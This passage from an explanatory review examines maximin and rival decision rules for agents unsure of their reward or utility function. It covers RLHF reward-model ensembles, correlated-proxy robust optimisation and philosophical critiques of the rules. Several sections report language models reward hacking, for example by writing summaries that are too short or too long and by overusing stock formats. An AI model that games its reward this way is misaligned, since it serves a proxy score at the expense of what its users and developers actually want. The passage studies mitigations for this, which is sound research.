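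Here ρ(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward function R, and λ lies between 0 and 1. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the probability distribution. With 100 equally likely reward functions and α = 0.95, it is the average of the five lowest returns.

This is still a maximin rule, but over a smaller set of weightings of the reward functions. CVaR is the lowest weighted average of the returns when no reward function's weight may exceed its probability divided by 1 − α. In the career example, suppose v1 has probability 0.7 and α is 0.5. The weight on v2 can then rise from 0.3 to at most 0.6, so x1 has a CVaR of 2 and an average of 3.5, while x3 scores 3 on both. The agent takes x1 if λ is above 2/3 and x3 if it is below. Brown and colleagues' method thus avoids extreme caution, but it requires probabilities for the reward functions,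 which pure maximin does not.

A linear program finds the best policy when the transition probabilities are known. Brown and colleagues report higher average returns and better protection against bad cases than earlier methods. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous actions and unknown transition probabilities, where the agent has to improve its policy by trial and error.

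### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often learn the reward from human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the language model is trained for too long, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

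In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. To measure true quality, they used a much larger reward model in place of human annotators. In half of the experiments they reversed 25% of its labels, since human annotators often disagree.

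In the first experiment, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30% with clean comparisons and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores gave similar improvements, so most of the gain doesn't depend on taking the minimum. But with noisy comparisons, averaging led to overoptimisation and taking the minimum didn't.

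They then trained the language model itself. Training on the minimum score reduced overoptimisation, but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced quality. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average score worked about as well as using the minimum.

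Coste and colleagues take the minimum for each answer, while the maximin rule takes it for the whole policy. Taking the minimum after each result makes a coin toss useless (Section 5), so a language model trained this way gains nothing by hedging with varied answers. But the method protects against overrated answers even if the true reward isn't in the ensemble, as long as each answer has at least one member that doesn't overrate it. This can be a different member for each answer.

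### Errors that every member shares

That protection fails when all the members overrate the same answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how often this happens in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks, two on summarisation and one on helpful dialogue.

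The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they predicted people's preferences between summaries correctly 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about language model answers that had been optimised for a high score. Given 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining scored different ones highest more than half the time.

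Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles with varied pretraining did best. But some forms of reward hacking persisted with every ensemble. Language models wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for general quality, and the dialogue assistant overused stock formats. Taking the minimum can't correct these faults if every member of the ensemble rewards them. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum generally performed worse than the average, the median, and the average minus the standard deviation.

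Taking the minimum also requires the reward functions to share a zero (Section 3), which comparisons don't provide. Comparisons show only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to both scores fits the annotators' choices equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each pair towards zero.

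Large ensembles take a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) use less by giving the members one shared network and separate final layers, and they report performance similar to that of a full ensemble. But members that share a network may be more likely to make the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of later work, mentions a comparison in which members with their own small adapters throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the final layer.

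### Learning cautiously from comparisons

Another approach defines the set mathematically instead of using an ensemble, for example as all reward functions that explain the annotators' comparisons nearly as well as the best one does. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such a set covers only the uncertainty due to having few comparisons. It leaves out uncertainty about which features of a text the pretrained model has learned to represent.

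*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that, for this kind of learning and under certain conditions on the set, the policy that is best for the least favourable reward also solves the maximin problem. Section 5 showed that this can fail because several policies may be equally good under the least favourable utility. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for departing from a starting policy, which can break such ties.

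In the careers example with x3 at 2, for instance, the least favourable utility assigns 2.5 to x1 and x2 and 2 to x3. Suppose the starting policy picks each career with equal probability, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy picks each career with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, which gives about 38% each for x1 and x2 and 23% for x3. This policy is unique and is also the maximin policy when the penalty is included, so the agent hedges while maximising a single function.

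### Every reward that correlates with a proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) instead consider a designer who has a proxy reward and a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. She believes the proxy has correlation r with the true reward in the situations that arise under the reference policy. The correlation may break down in other situations, which is where reward hacking happens. Their method, ORPO, maximises the proxy minus a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy.

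Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to every reward function with this correlation. They set each candidate's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 under the reference policy, which combines status quo normalisation with Section 3's equal variances. If the proxy R̃ has the same scale, the worst case of policy π is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]\;-\;\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2},$$

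where χ² measures how far the policy's state-action frequencies are from those of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy takes four actions equally often, the proxy scores two of them +1 and the other two −1, and the correlation r is 0.6. Always taking the same +1 action has χ² = 3 and a worst case of about −0.53, because the proxy could be wrong about that action. Taking the two +1 actions equally often has χ² = 1 and a worst case of 0.6. If one of them is worse than the proxy indicates, the other must be better, or the correlation would be lower than 0.6.

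The correlation doesn't restrict the reward for actions the reference policy never takes, so a policy that tries something new has no lower bound on its worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues leave such cases out of their worst-case scores and separately report how often they occur.

In each round, their algorithm runs the current policy, trains a classifier to estimate how that policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's, and adjusts the policy to raise the worst case. They tested it on five tasks, using only the proxy reward for training and the true reward for evaluation. In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion.

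| Task | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
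| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maximin beat the reference policy on all five tasks, while ORPO fell below it on the pandemic task. ORPO earned more true reward than maximin on three tasks, but its designers had used the true reward to tune it, and Liu and colleagues didn't do this for maximin. Maximin's caution thus reduced performance somewhat when the proxy was good enough, but prevented a loss when the proxy was poor. On the language-model task, maximin also beat a reward-model ensemble, which scored 16.12.

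The maximin algorithm greatly improved on ORPO's worst-case scores, but every maximin score in the table is still negative. The reference policy has an expected reward of zero under every candidate reward function, so its worst case is zero, and an exact maximin policy could never score below that. On this measure, keeping the reference policy unchanged would have been safer.

Liu and colleagues got positive worst cases, 0.20 on traffic and 0.65 on the pandemic, when they also limited the candidates to weighted sums of the proxy's features with no negative weights. However, the true rewards used features that the proxies lacked, such as the political cost of pandemic rules. When Liu and colleagues let the candidates use the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

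The designer must also guess r. In the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 led to true rewards between 6.65 and 8.24, all above the reference policy's 5.96. The true reward was only 0.13 with r at 0.1, and 0.37 with r at 0.9. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.1 to too much caution and the failure at 0.9 to too much trust in the proxy. But too much caution alone should have kept the machine close to the reference policy, with a reward of about 6, so the training may have gone wrong at 0.1. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate r when the designer has no better estimate.

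### One unknown reward or many people

A set of reward functions can also represent people who want different things. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns separate reward models for groups of annotators with different preferences. It then trains the language model to maximise the expected reward of the group that fares worst.

The mathematics is the same when the reward functions represent different users' preferences instead of possible versions of a single reward. Suppose nine in ten users want short answers and the rest want long ones, and an answer is worth 1 to users who want that kind and 0 to the others. Always writing short answers gives the majority 1 and the minority 0. The maximin policy writes each kind half the time and gives both groups an average of 0.5, which lowers the average over all users from 0.9 to 0.5.

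If the two reward functions instead expressed doubt about one user, a single question could settle which was right, and the machine could discard the other. When they describe two groups of people, both are correct, so the machine can't discard either. Questions then help only if the machine can answer each user differently. An ordinary ensemble can't replace separate reward functions for each group, because all its members are trained on the pooled comparisons and may all fit the majority's taste.

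### Pessimism that comes from beliefs

A machine can also maximise a worst case when it is certain of its goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs a vast range of computable hypotheses about its environment. Some of these hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, so the probabilities they give for what comes next add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying.

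Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent considers every way of distributing it over possible futures, which gives a set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate policies with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here the integral equals the lowest expected utility over that set. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's kind of maximin, which has a single utility function and a set of beliefs.

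If rewards are never negative and can be zero, AIXI's values are the same whether the missing probability is interpreted as death or as ignorance, because the worst possible future gives no reward, just as death does. Otherwise the values can differ. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action has an even chance each time of ending the interaction and otherwise gives 2. The reward at step t is weighted by 2<sup>−t</sup>. Under the death interpretation, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. Under the ignorance interpretation, if every possible reward is 1 or 2, the worst future still gives 1 per step, so the risky policy's value rises to 4/3. The pessimistic agent therefore takes a risk that the agent expecting death would refuse. Wyeth and Hutter add that treating the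 missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that one might look for a principled way to fill the gap with ordinary probabilities.

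## Is maximin the right response to not knowing one's values?

Suppose option A is worth 10 under v1 and 1 under v2, while option B is worth 2 under both. A maximin agent picks B for certain, since any chance of A lowers its worst case. It gives up 8 under v1 to gain 1 under v2. It would still pick B if A were worth a million under v1, because it judges each option only by its lowest value. Critics see this as the main reason to reject the rule.

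The agent also ignores the size of its gain under v2. If we multiply v2 by ten, A is worth 10 under both functions, while B is worth 2 under v1 and 20 under v2. B's advantage under v2 is now 10, which is more than A's advantage of 8 under v1, yet the agent switches to A. The agent compares levels of utility, whereas the complaint about giving up 8 to gain 1 depends on differences. Comparing those differences also requires a common unit, so someone who thinks that v1 and v2 have no true exchange rate (Section 3) can't say that the 8 is more than the 1.

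### What defenders can reply

One reply is that the set should contain only plausible utility functions. If the agent added v2 just to be safe, it should remove v2 and take A. If v2 may well be the agent's own utility function, then A and B may really be worth 1 and 2 to it, and B guarantees the 2. This reply works against critics who imagine absurd candidates, but not against those who accept that v2 is plausible and still think 8 matters more than 1.

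A second reply is that the agent can be as mildly cautious as it likes. Suppose it has a best guess w and, as in Section 8, moves every candidate towards it, keeping only a fraction ε of the original difference. Its worst case for a policy π is then

$$\min_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(1-\varepsilon)w+\varepsilon v_i\big]\;=\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]+\varepsilon\,\min_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v_i].$$

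If w is the equal average of v1 and v2, A scores 5.5 − 4.5ε and B scores 2, so the agent takes A whenever ε is below 7/9. Setting ε = 1 gives the original rule. Critics can reply that a best guess of this kind amounts to a set of probabilities. That is largely right, although a rough guess with a safety margin requires less of the agent than an exact prior.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the worst case over a ball of utility functions around a best guess f. If μ is a reference policy and the ball contains every function whose root-mean-square difference from f under μ is at most ε, the worst case of π is

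$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_x \pi(x)^2/\mu(x)}.$$

Let f again be the equal average and μ a fair coin flip between A and B. The agent takes A for certain until ε reaches about 2.5. At ε = 5 it takes A with a probability of 69%. As ε grows further it approaches the coin flip but never favours B, so caution here means staying close to the reference policy. *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* is a forum post about agents whose goals are closed convex sets of utility functions. A commenter on it worries that a worst-case agent does well only if its set is smooth enough, and asks whether planning for the worst 10% of possibilities would achieve the same thing.

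Defenders can also point out that the agent gives up less when it plans several choices together, like the town planner with two projects in Section 6. If it must also choose between A′, worth 1 under v1 and 10 under v2, and B′, worth 2 under both, it takes A and A′, for a total of 11 under each candidate. This doesn't help if the low values all fall under the same candidate.

### Six rules for the same choice

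| Rule | How it chooses | What it needs besides the set | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Highest worst case | A common zero and unit | B |
| Averaging with a prior | Highest average over the candidates | Probabilities and a common unit | A if v1 has a probability above 1/9 |
| Minimax regret | Smallest maximum shortfall from the best option | A common unit | A |
| Hurwicz's criterion | Highest weighted sum of best case and worst case | A common zero and unit, and a weight | A if the best case has a weight above 1/9 |
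| Levi's rule | Keeps options that are best under some function in the convex set, then takes the highest worst case | A common zero and unit | B |
| Maximality | Rejects an option only if another is better under every candidate | Nothing | Either |

The case for averaging rests on a theorem by John Harsanyi. If an agent's overall ranking of lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every candidate utility function gives them the same expected utility, it must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the candidates' expected utilities. If it also prefers one lottery to another whenever every candidate gives the first a higher expected utility, it can use weights that are never negative. Maximin agents reject independence, one of those axioms, so the dispute between averaging and maximin is largely about whether independence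 should hold across candidates as well as within each one.

Defenders of averaging can add that the agent often needs only a rough probability. Here it needs to know only whether v1's probability is above 1/9. Averaging does worse when the stakes under some candidates are enormous, as with Sophie's ban on lying in Section 3. The average may not even exist. Suppose candidate number n has probability 2<sup>−n</sup> and assigns a difference of 4<sup>n</sup> between two outcomes, with odd-numbered candidates ranking the first outcome higher and even-numbered ones the second. The weighted differences are 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, and their sum does not converge. Putting an upper limit on the size of utilities ensures that the average exists.

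### Minimising regret

Regret is how much less an option gives than the best available option under the same candidate. A has a regret of 0 under v1 and 1 under v2, while B has a regret of 8 under v1 and 0 under v2. An agent that minimises its largest regret therefore picks A. If it can randomise, it takes A with probability 8/9, which lowers its largest regret to 8/9.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use this rule to plan when the reward function is only partly known. If the true reward function is in the set of reward functions being considered, the chosen policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most its maximum regret. They reduce that regret by asking whether particular rewards exceed given bounds.

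Suppose the agent's candidates are all the blends of v1 and v2, so that A may be worth anything from 1 to 10. If the user confirms that A is worth at least 4, A beats B under every remaining candidate. A's maximum regret is then zero, so the agent can stop asking questions, even though A's value might be anywhere from 4 to 10. A maximin agent would know only that it was guaranteed 4, and couldn't tell from that whether another policy might be much better.

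Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin. To find a policy's maximum regret, the planner has to search over reward functions and, for each, over the policies that might have done better. If it can list the corners of the set of reward functions, it can solve one ordinary planning problem for each corner and then a linear program like the one in Section 5. If it knows the set only through inequalities, the problem is intractable in theory. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, discuss speeding up the computation by keeping a list of the policies that no other policy dominates. Such a list is generally too long to help much, so they add and remove policies as the user answers questions.

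The best-known fault of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose we add an option C, worth −5 under v1 and 12 under v2. The largest regrets are now 11 for A, 10 for B and 15 for C, so an agent that doesn't randomise switches from A to B. A defender can say that C shows how much the agent might be missing under v2. But C doesn't change how A compares with B under either candidate, and a maximin agent ranks A and B the same way with or without C.

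Minimax regret satisfies a form of independence that maximin violates. If A and B are each mixed 50–50 with a third option worth 0 under v1 and 10 under v2, the mixture with A is worth 5 under v1 and 5.5 under v2, and the mixture with B is worth 1 and 6. All the regrets halve, so the regret-minimising agent still prefers the mixture with A. The maximin agent preferred B to A but now prefers the mixture with A. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye 2011) treats minimax regret's dependence on irrelevant options as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity, since an agent with a single known utility function would never show it.

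### Weighing the best case against the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his criterion in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the axioms behind it to a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff. The criterion gives weight α to an option's best case and 1 − α to its worst, so A scores 10α + (1 − α) = 1 + 9α and B scores 2.

The threshold of 1/9 is the same as for averaging, but the two rules differ elsewhere. A prior gives v1 the same weight for every option, whereas a Hurwicz agent gives weight α to whichever candidate gives that option its highest value. With α = 0.7, the agent values x1 and x2 at 3.5 each and a coin flip between them at only 2.5, so it dislikes hedging. It also ignores every value between an option's highest and lowest. If there are a hundred candidates, an option worth 10 under one and 1 under the rest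 scores the same as an option worth 10 under ninety-nine and 1 under the last.

A discussion of *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an essay that considers the version with α = 1/2, contains another objection. Its example uses probability distributions, but it works equally well with four candidate utility functions. One option is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and another is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The first has the higher midpoint, 0 against −1. Now suppose that something else, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1, will happen whatever the agent does. The totals become 0, −2, 0 and 0 for the first option and −1, −1, 1 and −1 for the second, so the second now has the higher midpoint, 0 against −1.

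One commenter considers such reversals a serious fault in any account of which option is better. One reply in their defence is that the agent is comparing its expectations about total outcomes, which the background can affect differently for each option. Maximin also reverses its ranking in the same example, because the two options' worst-case values change from −1 and −2 to −2 and −1. Status quo normalisation prevents the reversal under both rules, because the background also occurs if the agent does nothing and so drops out of the comparison.

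### Ruling options out

The philosopher Isaac Levi separated the question of which options are admissible from how to choose among them. An option is admissible if it is best under at least one utility function in the convex set. The agent discards the rest and uses security, taken here as the lowest expected utility over the set, only to choose among the admissible options. A is best under v1 and B under v2, so both are admissible, and the agent takes B because its lowest expected utility is higher.

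If the agent can randomise, Levi's rule leads to the same policies as maximin. A maximin policy is best under the least favourable utility (Section 5), so it is admissible, and no policy is more secure. If the agent can't randomise, the two rules can choose different options. In the career example with x3 worth 2, every blend of v1 and v2 makes x1 or x2 worth at least 2.5, so Levi's agent rejects x3, which a maximin agent would choose. But if x2 is unavailable, x3 becomes admissible, and Levi's agent chooses it because it is more secure than x1. Levi's agent thus violates the same condition as the agent that minimises regret.

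In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) discusses admissibility without the tie-breaker for agents with many possible probability distributions. He objects that it leaves no room for a strict preference for known odds over unknown ones, which many people have and which may be reasonable. Admissibility alone also leaves no room for a strict preference for hedging between values, since it permits choosing x1 outright as well as flipping a coin between x1 and x2.

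Mogensen finds maximality at least as plausible. An agent that follows it has no preference between A and B and may choose either. Maximality is attractive because it doesn't impose a preference where the candidates disagree, but the same permissiveness causes its faults. With x3 at 2, it permits x3, which is best under no blend. It also allows an agent that receives two offers in turn to decline both, even if accepting both guarantees a gain, as with the pair of bets in Section 1. A maximin agent that looks ahead accepts the first offer because it knows it will then accept the second.

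Mogensen illustrates how permissive maximality is with the example of a donor choosing between a charity that distributes malaria nets and one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives has distant effects on population, growth and the risk of human extinction, and these may matter far more than the immediate benefit. If the nets do more expected good overall under some of the donor's possible probability distributions and less under others, maximality permits either gift. The donor's uncertainty is partly about values, such as whether it is good in itself for more people with worthwhile lives to exist.

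Mogensen objects that rationality may permit maximin's pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He adds that a maximin agent may pay to avoid free information (see Section 7). He knows of no rule that is better than maximality all things considered.

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises a further objection to maximality in its comments, which is that small changes to the set of candidates have large effects. If the agent is sure that the weight on v1 is at least 0.12, A is better under every candidate. If it is sure only that the weight is at least 0.10, A and B are unranked, even though A may be worth five times as much as B. A commenter replies that each member of the set is one admissible way to represent what the agent knows, and that members at the edge are no less authoritative than the rest, so the agent has no reason to favour either option when two members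 disagree.

### Choosing between moral theories

Philosophers have applied some of these rules to moral uncertainty. Let v1 and v2 be the values that two moral theories assign to A and B, and suppose someone has 30% credence in the first theory and 70% in the second.

Choiceworthiness is the value that a theory gives an option, and maximising expected choiceworthiness is the same as averaging. A has an expected choiceworthiness of 3.7 and B has 2, so someone who maximises it chooses A. Someone who follows their favourite theory, the one in which they have most credence, chooses B and would do so however much A was worth under the first theory.

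The main advantage of the favourite-theory approach is that it needs no common scale. But the choice it recommends depends on how one divides up theories. Someone with 60% credence in the first theory would choose A. Suppose they then distinguish three versions of that theory, each with 20% credence and all in agreement about A and B. The second theory, at 40%, becomes their favourite, and they switch to B. Splitting a theory like this changes neither the expected choiceworthiness nor the worst case.

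In the bargaining approach, the theories negotiate like people with different interests. John Nash's solution maximises the product of what each party gains over a disagreement point, the result if they fail to agree. If the disagreement point is worth zero under both theories and the credences serve as exponents, a person who takes A with probability a maximises

$$(2+8a)^{0.3}\,(2-a)^{0.7},$$

which gives a = 0.425. With equal credences, a is 7/8. Multiplying either theory's values by a positive number doesn't change the result, so bargaining avoids the need for a common unit.

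The bargaining outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point. If failure to agree means B, any move towards A is worse according to the second theory, so the person stays with B. If failure means A, they stay with A. The disagreement point could also be a lottery over which theory gets its way, but every mixture of A and B is already efficient, so bargaining would leave that lottery unchanged.

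Bargaining is closely related to maximin, because a committee that maximises a product behaves like a maximin agent with a suitable utility set (Section 4). A commenter on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* uses this to interpret convex sets of utility functions less pessimistically. On this reading, an agent can compromise if it gets at least half as much good from a 50% chance of what it wants as from getting it for certain. The commenter also notes that multiplying in this way still works in cases like the endless series above, where the ordinary average doesn't exist.

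### Soares's case against the rule

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares (So8res) criticizes maximin over beliefs, mainly because it doesn't provide the caution that attracts people to it. He describes two boxes, each with two drawers. The player doesn't know which box is in front of them and has no probability for either.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | $2 for sure |
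| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) | $10 for sure |

A maximin player who values money at face value opens drawer A because its lowest average payoff is $3, compared with $2 for the alternative, even though the player then loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. The player is cautious only about which box it is and takes no precautions against other risks.

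This partly carries over to utilities. An agent that is unsure of its utility function also takes ordinary gambles when even the least favorable candidate function rates them worth taking. But if the agent is unsure how bad it would be to lose $1,000, some candidate functions will assign drawer A a very low expected utility, and the agent will open drawer B. The more the agent doubts its own tolerance for risk, the more cautious the utility version of the rule makes it.

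Soares thinks caution belongs in the utility numbers. He would take a sure $100 over a bet that loses $898 if a thousand-sided die lands on 1 and otherwise pays $101, even though the bet pays slightly more on average. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the bet, because the numbers would already include his dislike of large losses. An agent that doesn't know which numbers are right can't follow this advice directly. It could average its candidate utility functions and treat the result as its utility, an approach Harsanyi's theorem supports. But each candidate specifies only how to treat risk if that candidate is correct. The two sides disagree about how to treat a gamble over which candidate is correct, and the candidates themselves don't settle that.

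He also objects that the rule arbitrarily divides uncertainty into a part about which the agent assumes the worst and a part that it weighs by probability. The division is less arbitrary with utilities, since an outcome's probability is different from its value. But it blurs when doubts about value come from doubts about fact. In the rental car example in Section 4, the driver has to decide whether her future mileage belongs with the probabilities or with the candidate utility functions.

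Soares accepts worst-case planning against a real adversary. Nobody chooses a person's values to spite them, so that argument gives most agents no reason to use maximin. An exception is a machine searching for policies that score well on an imperfect reward, because the search favors policies that the reward wrongly scores too high (Section 10). Soares also concedes that maximin can be a useful habit for people, who tend to be overconfident and to value each extra dollar less than the last.

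His question "Why ain't you rich?" is harder to put to an agent that is unsure of its values. Two bettors can count their money and agree on who has more. But if one agent takes A and another takes B, the first is better off by v1 and the second by v2, so they can't compare their success without settling whether v1 or v2 is correct.
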